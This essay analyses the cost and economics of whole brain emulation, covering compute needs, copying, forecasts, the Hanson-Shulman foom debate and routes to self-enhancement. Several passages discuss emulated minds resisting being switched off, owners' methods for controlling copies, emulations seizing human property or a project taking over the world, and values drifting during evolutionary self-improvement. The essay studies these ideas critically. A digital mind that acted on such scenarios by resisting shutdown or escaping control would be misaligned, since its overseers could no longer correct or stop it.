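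It would be unfair to treat the Fudan result as a limit, because its processors had only 16 gigabytes of memory each, a fifth of an H100's, and its neurons fired 7 to 30 times a second, probably more often than a real brain's. But the forum estimate still requires a simulation to run more than 300 times faster than Fudan's, with only 1.4 times as many chips and much more complicated neurons. Better software could close much of the gap, since neuroscientists have only recently begun to use large clusters, while engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training across thousands of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues think simulating a human brain in real time may be feasible before very long, though nobody has demonstrated it yet.

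### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. For the detailed emulation:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

For Carlsmith's estimate:

10¹⁵ operations per second / 67 × 10¹² per chip ≈ 15 chips, or $30 an hour

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation that ran all year would cost about $350 million. The forum writer estimates that an experienced professional costs about $200 an hour, so each hour of the emulation's work would cost 200 times as much if it ran in real time, and 40 times as much if it ran at five times human speed. Few jobs are worth that, and the same 20,000 chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. At $30 an hour, an emulation working round the clock would cost about $260,000 a year. A company could then profitably run as many as it had chips for, and use some of the profit to buy more chips. Whether emulations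 could drive fast growth therefore depends heavily on how much biological detail they need.

However, the $30 figure can't apply to an emulation that stores every synapse. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or about one-twentieth of a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses. Storing one bit for each, enough to record whether the synapse is strong or weak, would take about 270 chips.

| System | Main limit | H100s | Cost per hour |
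|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation, every synapse updated at every step | Moving data | 400,000 to 1 million | $800,000 to $2 million |
| Detailed emulation, synapses updated when spikes arrive | Storing data | 10,000 to 40,000 | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second and one bit per synapse | Storing data | About 270 | About $530 |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, ignoring memory | Arithmetic | About 15 | About $30 |

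The third row is generous, because one bit wouldn't even record where a synapse leads. A program that fitted on fifteen chips would have to reproduce what the brain does without keeping its wiring, so it would be either a brain-like AI or a compressed imitation of an emulation. A sudden take-off is most plausible at the prices of those systems, and copying a brain accurately would not by itself produce either of them.

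Some emulations could also need a finer model than the detailed version. If each neuron required 100 compartments instead of five, simulating the neurons in real time would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That would require about 46,000 H100s, even with half-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

### Ways to cut the cost

Event-driven simulation is the safest way to reduce computation, because for common synapse models it gives the same answer as updating the synapses constantly. It works less well for detailed neuron models, whose voltage keeps changing between spikes, and when many neurons fire at once, because the program then has to track a huge number of events.

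Storing numbers at half precision is riskier for learning, because these numbers are accurate to only about three digits. If a synapse has a strength of 1 and an experience should raise it by 0.0001, the computer rounds the result back to 1. A thousand such experiences should make the synapse 10 percent stronger, but the emulation would learn nothing from them. Programmers can avoid this by keeping the slow-changing numbers at full precision, which would raise the memory needed from about 3.5 to 4.5 petabytes and the number of chips to about 56,000.

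Deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses would save the most memory, but it could harm the emulation. Although a small share of synapses are much stronger than the rest, a thousand weak ones can together influence a neuron as much as ten strong ones. Some weak synapses might also have grown stronger as the person learned something new. An emulation without them might pass a short test, and its difficulty learning might become clear only months later.

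Builders could also simplify parts of the brain that contribute less to reasoning. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, contains most of the brain's neurons, so using simpler neurons there would save a lot of arithmetic and might allow a higher speed. It would save little memory, because the cerebellum has relatively few synapses. Yamazaki's cerebellum model had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3 percent of a whole brain's total.

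Neuromorphic computers, which have circuits laid out like networks of neurons, place memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic and compute mostly when spikes occur. One of the largest, Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these machines by neuron count and more than 1,300 by synapse count. Neuromorphic circuits suit simple neuron models better than detailed ones, so anyone who chose them for an emulation would be assuming that simple models are enough.

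Ordinary progress in hardware will also help, but less than the growth in chips' peak speed suggests. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for arithmetic, ten for memory and fourteen for the links. Emulations depend mostly on memory and links, so they would get cheaper more slowly than programs that depend on arithmetic. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about enough for one detailed human emulation that can learn.

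### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

The largest possible saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one. AI companies already do this with language models. They could record an emulation's responses to many situations and train an ordinary neural network to respond in the same way. That network could use the fast matrix circuits that an emulation can't, and it wouldn't need to store 170 trillion synapses.

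How well this works depends on the data available to train the student. An emulation, unlike a living brain, lets researchers record every spike. If the brain divides into regions with clear inputs and outputs, they could train a replacement for each region on billions of signals a second. If it doesn't, they might have to rely on the emulation's speech and actions, which provide far less information.

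The forum writer guesses that developers could distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years. To learn how someone's beliefs and skills develop over a year, the student needs examples of whole years. At $40,000 an hour, one example would cost about $350 million to run in real time. At five times human speed, it would cost $70 million and take ten weeks. Running many copies would produce more examples at once, but wouldn't finish any one of them sooner. The writer also raises a moral objection, since producing the data could mean putting an emulated person through years of experience.

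A distilled network would be a simulation, not an emulation, so it could fail in situations that its training didn't cover, such as a new field of research. A company might accept that for routine work, but to make discoveries the network would need to have picked up its teacher's ability to learn, which is what short examples show least.

Distillation could still matter a great deal for take-off, because it would come after the first emulation, perhaps soon after. Once a detailed emulation worked, researchers could remove one feature at a time and see whether the emulation still behaved normally, which nobody can do today. If most of the detail turned out to be unnecessary, the cost might fall a hundredfold within a few years without better chips. Tests of quick reactions would take minutes, but checking that a cheaper version still learned normally over a year would take at least ten weeks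 at five times human speed, and a failed test would mean starting again.

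## How quickly could emulations multiply after the first one?

Once an emulation works, its owner can make a second one without another scan. At 2 petabytes, the files would take less than six hours to cross a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second. Each copy also needs a computer, so the number of emulations that can run at once is:

N = C / c

C is the total computing power available to emulations, and c is the power that each one needs.

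### How many copies could today's chips run?

Suppose AI companies own chips equal to 40 million H100s and use all of them for emulations.

| Kind of emulation | H100s for each one | Number that could run |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| One bit per synapse | 270 | About 150,000 |
| Carlsmith's estimate, ignoring memory | 15 | About 2.7 million |

At five times human speed, the most optimistic estimate, 2,000 detailed emulations would do the work of about 10,000 people, roughly the staff of a large engineering firm. Running them would use up every chip. The kind of emulation that needs the least computing power would add millions of skilled workers, all of whom could be copies of one expert in chip design.

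Once all the chips are in use, the population can grow only if C rises or c falls. If C doubled every year and c halved every two years, N would grow 2.8-fold a year. New chips need factories and electricity. At 700 watts a chip, one detailed emulation would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 homes. But a more efficient program could reach every existing computer within days. Distillation might cut c a hundredfold, which would let the same chips run 200,000 emulations instead of 2,000.

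### Which technology will arrive last?

An emulation needs adequate scanning, neuroscience and computing. If computing is the last to be ready, researchers will already have the scan and the model and be waiting for an affordable machine, so the first emulation will run alone. If neuroscience is last, chips may have been getting cheaper for decades while researchers worked out how to turn scans into models. The resulting surplus of cheap computing power, called a hardware overhang, could be large enough to run thousands or millions of copies soon after the first one works.

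Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely each case is. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

- **Detail.** The level of detail that an emulation needs is centred on the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, but can be finer or coarser. It sets the computing power required.
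- **Budget.** A project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computers.
- **Computing.** Computing power per dollar follows a curve fitted to historical data, which rises and eventually levels off.
- **Scanning.** Serious research begins at some point in the next 30 years and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- **Neuroscience.** Work on interpreting the scans begins at the same time, but its length is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

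The first emulation arrives when the slowest of computing, neuroscience and scanning is ready. In the model's simulated futures, computing came last 56 percent of the time, neuroscience 35 percent and scanning 8 percent. Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when the first one arrived, because emulations start to compete with human workers at about that price. When computing came last, the overhang was between 0.001 and 1. Otherwise it was most often below 1,000, but the model also produced overhangs of several billion and even 10¹⁶. The largest overhangs came from futures in which brains were simple and the breakthrough came late, and Sandberg has doubts about how seriously to take them.

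The dates depend heavily on how computing improves, as Sandberg's alternative versions show.

| Computing data and trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Futures where computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None |

All these dates are conditional on emulation arriving. Including the 20 percent of futures without enough computing power, the main version of the model gives about a 40 percent chance of emulation by 2064. That figure is still conditional on scientists being able to solve the neuroscience. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

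Sarma and colleagues cite the 2008 roadmap for a forecast of a 50 percent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. The forecast almost certainly comes from Sandberg's 2014 working paper, which has the same figure, and it assumes that emulation will arrive at some point.

Evidence since 2014 has made it more likely that scanning or neuroscience will be the last requirement to be met. Computers large enough for one detailed emulation already exist, but nobody has a human connectome or the rules for turning one into a working model. A large overhang still isn't guaranteed, because the first emulation could be very expensive to run. At $40,000 an hour, a detailed emulation would have to become 200 times cheaper to match a $200-an-hour professional. If the cost fell 1.6-fold every two years, the rate at which memory bandwidth has improved, that would take about 23 years. An emulation that first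 ran in 2035 would cost nearly $5,000 an hour and would be mainly of scientific interest. One that first ran in 2064 would cost about $5 an hour, and its owners could immediately put many copies to work.

The last technology to arrive also determines how much warning people get. If computing is the bottleneck, they would probably see working emulations of small animals years before a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of apparent failure, when few people were still paying attention. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) didn't expect emulations soon, if ever. One of them pointed to failures in the European Union's Human Brain Project, which Sandberg had listed among the signs that serious work was starting.

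### Hanson's race without a single winner

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008, along with guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" means a very sudden rise in capability. Hanson and Shulman agreed that cheap emulations would transform the economy but disagreed about whether one group could take control of it.

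In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson predicts that dozens of groups will try to build an emulation once a 1 percent chance of success costs less than $1 billion. He expects most to fail within a decade. When one succeeds, the news will draw huge investment to its rivals, and since he can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He expects the leader to cut the cost of its emulation quickly by several factors of ten, then much more slowly as the easy savings run out.

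Sales begin when an emulation costs less than the human workers it could replace. Even then, the seller may need months or years to get regulatory approval and persuade customers to reorganise their work. During that time, employees change jobs, suppliers share what they know and competitors copy what works. Hanson expects the leading company to make trillions of dollars, and thinks a leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he doesn't expect either to take over the world. The economy then settles into a faster rate of growth.

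Wages fall because anyone with a spare computer can add a worker. Suppose a job pays $200 an hour and an emulation that can do it costs $5 an hour to run. Owners will keep making copies until competition pushes the pay down to about $5. Most people could no longer earn a living from work. Hanson expects them to live comfortably on their investments, but people without investments would not have that income.

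In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller thinks the first emulation will appear before it is worth selling. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, enough to prove that its emulation worked, even if it ran at a tenth of human speed. Everyone would then know that cheap emulations were coming. Miller fears that this would start a military race between the United States and China, so a long warning might make the transition more dangerous.

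### Shulman's case for one winner

In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman starts from the moment when an emulation of one of the project's own engineers becomes cheaper than hiring another person. The project no longer has to search for experts, because it can copy the ones it has, and its progress depends on how many computers it can get. Shulman describes the result with three quantities:

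ds/dt = h × e(s)

- s is the research done so far, in researcher-years.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as research makes emulations more efficient.

Suppose 2,000 people worked for ten years to build the first emulation, so s is 20,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that the project now has enough hardware to run 2,000 emulated researchers at human speed. The table shows how long each doubling of their number would take.

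| Total research needed to double efficiency | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| Twice as much | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.4 times as much | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Shulman writes that steady doubling would need a finely balanced relation between research and efficiency, and that ten times as much hardware would cause an immediate explosion. His equation supports only the weaker claim that ten times the hardware would divide every time in the table by ten. Whether growth slows, as in the top row, or accelerates, as in the bottom row, depends on how quickly further savings become hard to find, not on the amount of hardware.

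A large enough overhang would still make the difference unimportant at first. If the project could run 2.7 million emulated researchers from the start, even the top row's three doublings would take less than six weeks in total. But the equation leaves out experiments that extra copies can't shorten, such as the ten-week test of whether a cheaper emulation still learns normally.

Shulman expects a government to take over any such project and give it much of the country's computing power, enough for many millions of copies. But 40 million chips would run only 2,000 detailed emulations, so his scenario requires far more hardware or emulations that need much less computing power. If a company stayed independent, he suggests it could secretly sell books, games and music made by its emulations and spend the income on computers.

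Hanson replies that Shulman misunderstands what it would cost the leader to use its own emulations. Suppose an emulation costs $50 an hour to run and would rent for $200. A company that keeps it for research gives up $200 an hour of income, which is also what a competitor would pay to rent one. Cheap production makes the company rich, but doesn't make its research any cheaper than a competitor's. Miller adds that a promising competitor could borrow whatever money it needed.

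This argument holds if the leader can rent out as many emulations as it likes at $200. If renting them out would reveal how they work or flood the market, the leader would lose little by keeping them for itself, and its real cost would fall towards $50. Competitors couldn't rent emulations at any price and would have to hire people. Yudkowsky compares this to buying researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Whether the leader gets this advantage depends mainly on how long it can keep its methods secret. Shulman points out that companies and armies have kept important secrets for months or years, while Hanson thinks human projects leak too much for a long lead.

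Shulman and Hanson also disagree about loyalty. Shulman argues that a project could scan a few skilled people who share its aims, test copies of them under pressure, and regularly restore the copies from earlier files so that their values don't drift. This would produce an organisation of millions, more united in purpose than any human group has been. Hanson instead expects companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and notes that twins fight and ideological movements split. His objection is weaker for copies that run for a week and then restart from the same file than for copies that live separate lives for years, though the restarted copies would forget anything they learned that week.

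### Would outdated copies accept being switched off?

Shulman's "Evicting Brain Emulations" uses Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. In this scenario, a server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language appears, and copies of another programmer, Bob, learn it first. The Alices earn barely enough to rent their computers, so when demand for their skills falls, they can't pay and their owners switch them off. Millions of them know in advance that this will happen, and most other emulations expect the same fate eventually.

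Either the Alices resist, and human owners may lose their property, or the owners have reliable ways to make emulations obey. Shulman argues that a government could use such methods to build an obedient population and take control of the world. Hanson therefore can't assume that emulations will be easy to control while dismissing the danger that someone will use that control to gain power.

Hanson answers in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that many poor societies have accepted early death, slavery and extreme inequality without being totalitarian. Owners could promise outdated copies a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. They could also replace copies gradually, spread them across locations, train each group in several skills, or simulate a revolt and avoid the minds that joined it. He doesn't know which method would work best but is willing to bet that one of them would work.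 When Shulman says these methods are themselves powerful forms of control, Hanson compares them to repossessing cars and checking job applicants' records, which have not produced dictatorships.

The comparison with cars is weak because a car can't anticipate being taken. Still, Shulman doesn't show how control over workers would become control over rival countries. The exchange on that point ends with him saying that he has a detailed model of this, but that it would take many more posts to explain.

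The danger of a revolt also depends on how fast emulations run. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a review on Econlib, calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a calendar year would be about 40 percent. That figure assumes roughly 100 generations a year. At five times human speed, a 25-year generation would last five calendar years, and the same 0.5 percent risk per generation would give a yearly chance of 0.1 percent.

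### Could the economy double every month?

Hanson developed his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation). According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects companies to scan only a few hundred to a thousand people, mostly very productive ones, and make billions or even trillions of copies of each. He assumes that the economy would double every month, compared with about every 15 years now. After two years at that rate, it would be almost 17 million times larger.

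His main reason, which he explains in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), is that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Economists often describe output with a formula like this one:

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 26 percent, because there aren't enough people to use the new machines well. If it doubles both, output doubles. In a human economy, labour grows slowly because people take decades to raise. In an emulation economy, labour can grow as fast as factories produce computers, so the economy could double in the time its factories take to make another set of everything they use.

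To estimate how long this would take, Hanson uses a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take about five weeks.

Hanson also draws on the history of economic growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Each transition made growth many times faster, and Hanson suggests that the next one could do the same. From this pattern, his book derives a doubling time of a week to a month. The rounded figures above give a slower range of about three weeks to three months. Both estimates rest on two past transitions, which are very little evidence about a third.

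Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including planning rules, scarce materials and essential tasks that emulations do badly, so people must do them. Suppose a new factory takes 100 days to build, and 10 of those days go on inspections that only people can do. Even if emulations did everything else instantly, construction would be only ten times faster. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's annual growth rate, and in a shorter post on Econlib (2016) he says the world economy will never double in a year.

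Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which bottleneck no technology could ever double in a year. This is a good answer to the claim that such growth could never happen, but a weaker defence of Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling, because an economy can grow quickly only when everything it needs grows quickly. For example, solar panels take many months to generate as much energy as went into making them, so an economy that relied on new panels couldn't double every month.

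More recent estimates for an economy run by AI and robots fall between Caplan's figure and Hanson's. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that, with current production methods and machines running almost constantly, the economy could double in roughly 6 to 10 months at the fastest, about 20 to 30 times faster than today. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that, with abundant AI labour, the number of robots might at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling, and that better technology could eventually shorten the doubling time to weeks or days.

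These estimates assume that robots can do the physical work. A brain emulation supplies only the mind, so an emulated electrician would need a robot body as capable as a human one. An emulation economy might grow quickly in software and design long before it could build houses or chip factories any faster. Monthly doubling is conceivable after great advances in manufacturing. For the early stages, doubling in about a year is a more reasonable guess, and only if robots are already good and governments allow rapid construction.

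### What extra copies can and can't do

An ordinary research team has a few outstanding members and many average ones. A team of emulations could consist entirely of copies of the best member, which would raise the team's average ability even if the best member were no better than before. If emulations can learn, training them would also take much less effort, because one copy could study a new field for five subjective years, which takes a year at five times human speed, and every later copy would start with that knowledge. A company could test a thousand designs at once and keep whichever worked.

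However, copies of one person share the same blind spots. If an engineer has never understood a certain kind of mathematics, a million copies won't understand it either, at least until one of them learns it. Scanning a thousand different people reduces this problem, but no copy starts out more able than the most able person scanned. Groups can do better than their typical members. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an online chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They lost, but they played far better than most of them could have alone.

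If emulations were cheap and computers were plentiful when the first emulation appeared, growth in the number of emulations could cause a fast take-off in the amount of work done. Emulations would do decades of ordinary research and engineering in a few years, wherever the work could be divided among many workers and didn't have to wait for slow experiments. To go beyond what any human team could do, some of the copies would have to discover how to improve the brain they were copied from.

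## Could emulations make themselves more intelligent?

An accurate copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. To make a more intelligent emulation, researchers or the emulations themselves would have to copy more able people, change the copied brain or connect it to other software. No human emulation exists on which to test these methods, so the evidence comes from people, animals, evolution and ordinary programs.

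Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists what digital minds might do better than people. Faster hardware, more memory and copying would help without changing how the mind works. Larger gains might come from improving the mind's algorithms, editing its motivation or adding mental modules that each specialise in one kind of information. Sotala suspects that such changes would be harder for an emulation than for a designed AI. Engineers can build an AI to be easy to modify, while an emulation has whatever structure evolution and experience gave it, and people may copy that structure before they understand it.

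### Choosing people and moments

The safest improvement leaves the brain alone. A company could test many volunteers and scan the most able. If ability follows a bell curve, this is how far the best volunteer would typically be above the average:

| People tested | Standard deviations above average | As an IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 173 |

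The gains from testing more people shrink quickly. Testing 100 people instead of 10 raises the expected top score by about one standard deviation, but testing a million instead of a thousand raises it by only 1.6. An imperfect test reduces the gains further. If scores had a correlation of 0.5 with research ability, the top scorer among 1,000 people would be expected to be about 1.6 standard deviations above average as a researcher.

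This kind of selection also works only once. After a company copies its best volunteer, all the copies start out identical, so further selection requires new differences among them.

People work better at some times than at others. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the owner would start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterwards. For longer work, the emulation would first study the problem, and the owner would save it again once it was ready. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

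There is good evidence that tiredness and boredom reduce people's output, so preventing them would likely make emulations more productive. But this wouldn't raise their underlying ability, and Shulman describes the gain as a one-time multiplier.

Shulman expects more from education. A company could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best and use them as the starting point for the next round. This would build up skill without anyone having to understand the brain. The method requires an emulation that can learn, and nobody knows how much an already exceptional adult would gain from better teaching.

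### Changing the copied brain

Researchers could also adjust the settings of the model's neurons and synapses. Shulman suggests imitating the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Researchers could change one type of cell in one region, which a pill can't do, and restore a saved copy of the emulation if the change went wrong. But the model would have to include the relevant chemistry, and today's brain models leave most of it out. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but occasionally to improve it.

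As an example of the gains from better algorithms, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But the programmers knew exactly what their program had to calculate, so they could replace one method with another. An emulation's builders would have a list of 170 trillion synapses but little idea what most of them did.

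An emulation might try to become more intelligent by adding cortex. The birth canal and the body's energy supply limit the size of a living brain, while a larger emulation needs only more chips. Sotala cites studies that link brain size to intelligence among rats, among people and across species. The link is weak among people, with a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ according to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Even if larger brains caused all of the associated difference in IQ, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add only 4.5 IQ points, and childhood nutrition or health may explain some of the correlation. Yudkowsky also points out that a 25 percent larger brain can't be enough for superintelligence, because people's brains already vary by that much.

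New cortex would also start without useful connections. Children take many years to develop theirs. An adult emulation would need accurate update rules to connect the extra neurons, and time to learn to use them. If this took ten subjective years, an emulation running at five times human speed would need two calendar years.

Other software is easier to add but harder to integrate. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue cup as blue in yellow or red light, the module would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. Nobody knows how to connect such a module to a person's thoughts. An emulation could use a calculator or an AI model through a simulated screen, but human engineers can already use these tools through an ordinary one.

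### Letting emulations evolve

Some writers on AI safety have argued that emulations could set off an intelligence explosion before anyone understood how brains work, by running an evolutionary search on themselves:

1. Make many copies of one emulation and change each of them slightly at random.
2. Test the copies for general intelligence.
3. Keep the best, delete the rest and make new copies with further changes.
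4. Repeat until the copies are intelligent enough to work out how to improve themselves deliberately.

Searching for useful changes to an emulated brain would introduce differences that copying alone doesn't. Researchers could also combine improvements, because every copy descends from the same brain and has matching neurons. If one change helped memory and another helped concentration, they could try both in a single copy. They couldn't merge the brains of two different people in this way.

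The same writers warn that the emulations' values would probably drift. The tests measure only ability, so a change that made a copy cleverer but indifferent to other people would pass. Sotala describes a related danger called wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An emulation grieving for its friends might make itself believe they were still alive, and then see no reason to undo the change.

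One suggested precaution is to leave a long time between rounds of improvement, so that each improved generation can look for ways to protect its values. Another is to stop once the copies are slightly more intelligent than people and have them work on safe AI instead. Both require everyone with the technology to cooperate. Shulman expects competition to discourage this, since a company that refused a profitable but risky change could lose its market to one that accepted it. A search for improvements would also create large numbers of damaged minds, and the people who volunteer to let this happen to their own copies may not be the most cautious.

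### What a search would cost

The cost of a search depends mainly on how long each test lasts. The table shows one round with 1,000 copies running at five times human speed. A detailed emulation costs $40,000 per hour of real time, or $8,000 per subjective hour. The cheaper kind costs about $30 if we use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing needs and ignore the memory problem.

| Test | Detailed emulations | Cheapest emulations | Time on the clock |
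|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of puzzles | $8 million | $30,000 | 12 minutes |
| A 40-hour work project | $320 million | $1.2 million | 8 hours |
| A year of learning and research | $70 billion | $260 million | 10 weeks |

Testing 1,000 detailed copies at once would take 20 million H100 chips. With fewer chips, the rental cost would be the same, but each round of tests would take longer.

The risk of harm limits how much the search can change in each copy. If each change had a 50 percent chance of doing serious harm, a copy with ten changes would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding serious harm. The search therefore has to make small changes, which produce small gains.

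Suppose, using invented numbers, that the changed copies average 2 IQ points below the original, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 points above that average, or 1.2 points above the original. If the search could repeat this gain 25 times, the total would be about 30 points. The 25 rounds would take five hours and cost $200 million with one-hour tests, about eight days and $8 billion with 40-hour tests, or five years and $1.75 trillion with year-long tests.

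Short tests would make evolution very fast, but they may measure the wrong thing. If the one-hour test had a correlation of only 0.5 with real ability, the copy with the best score would typically be 0.4 points worse than the original. A change that helped with puzzles might also damage the ability to learn a new field over several months, which matters most for further research. The example is also optimistic in assuming that good and bad changes form a bell curve around the average. In a finely adjusted brain, large harmful effects are likely to be much more common than large helpful ones.

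Evolutionary search is therefore a plausible way to make modest improvements, especially if emulations become cheap. It would lead to an intelligence explosion only if short tests could predict long-term ability and the search kept finding useful changes. Another suggestion is to select embryos for intelligence and scan the people they grow into. This would create far fewer damaged minds, but the first of them would take about twenty years to grow up.

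### Faster thinking and smarter thinking

An old argument relies on speed alone, so it doesn't require changing the brain. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are programs, they can move to the new computers and do the next two years' work in one year, then the next in six months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point the speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky made this argument as a teenager. By 2013 he no longer expected faster chips to matter much, partly because building chip factories is slow and the speed of a single sequence of calculations had hardly improved since 2004.

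In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that running an entire virtual world faster, including its inhabitants, would not make any of them more intelligent. The inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down. Outsiders would see them do more and more in each hour until nobody could follow. Adding more inhabitants would not make any individual more intelligent either, though Hutter allows that a large society might become more intelligent as a whole, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant.

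If only the emulation speeds up, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve, but it gets less new information per subjective hour. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

Hutter's point applies to research on enhancement because both the researchers and their subjects would be emulations. However fast the computers are, a learning test that lasts a year for the subjects also lasts a year for researchers running at the same speed. The researchers could pause themselves until the results came in, but they wouldn't get the results any sooner.

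Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a perfect player, for example, however fast they think. His formal measure of intelligence, which averages performance over all possible tasks, also has a maximum. He sees no good argument that humans are close to that maximum, and notes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, describes him as unsure whether a mind could be much more intelligent than a person, but sure that there is plenty of room for improvement overall. Intelligence may therefore have an upper limit, but that gives little reason to expect enhancement to stop soon after the human level.

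### When does improvement feed on itself?

Better researchers make discoveries faster, but discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky compares this balance to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

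Current models of take-off use a similar condition, which can be written with a version of Shulman's equation for emulated researchers. Let R be all the research done so far and S the research ability of the emulated workforce, both set to 1 at the start:

S = R^r

dR/dt = S

Each doubling of R produces r doublings of S, which gives:

growth rate of S = r × R^(r − 1)

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the earlier example of 2,000 emulated researchers, r was 0.5 when doubling their efficiency took four times as much research, and about 2 when it took 1.4 times as much.

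Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* applies this reasoning to AI that improves AI software while computing power stays the same. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible under those conditions, even with better algorithms. In Forethought's model, the result depends on the returns to research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself when a 1 percent rise in the level of technology raises the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent. In the equations above, that elasticity is 2 − 1/r, so this condition is the same as r > 1. In industries from farming to computer chips, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries has been well below this threshold,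 and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Emulations could change this because their discoveries would also improve the researchers themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would pass the threshold for an intelligence explosion if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the recent effect is 9 percent and rising. On these estimates, a research workforce can improve itself and still fall short of an explosion. They add that crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary spurt, since the returns can fall later. Nobody can make the same calculation for emulations, because there are no enhanced emulations to measure. But a temporary spurt seems likely if the early gains come from choosing better people to emulate and removing tiredness, because neither can be repeated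 for long.

### More researchers or faster ones?

The condition is stricter when the gains come from extra workers. Ten researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast as one, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. Suppose N workers do as much useful research as N^λ workers would if they never duplicated work or waited. Progress accelerates only if λ × r is above 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the useful work, and r must be above 2.

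Yudkowsky thinks human science gains far more from extra time than from extra people. Discoveries often have to be made in order. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before learning about electricity. He also thinks adding people helps so little in large part because of bureaucracy and the slowness of speech, which might hold back a group of digital minds less. Emulations would still have to talk to one another, because nobody knows how to copy a single idea from one brain to another. But copies of the same emulation could at least start with the same training.

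Faster researchers avoid most of these problems because the same team finishes the same steps sooner. But detailed emulations could run at about five times human speed at best, so speed would provide a single boost, and continued growth would require more or better minds.

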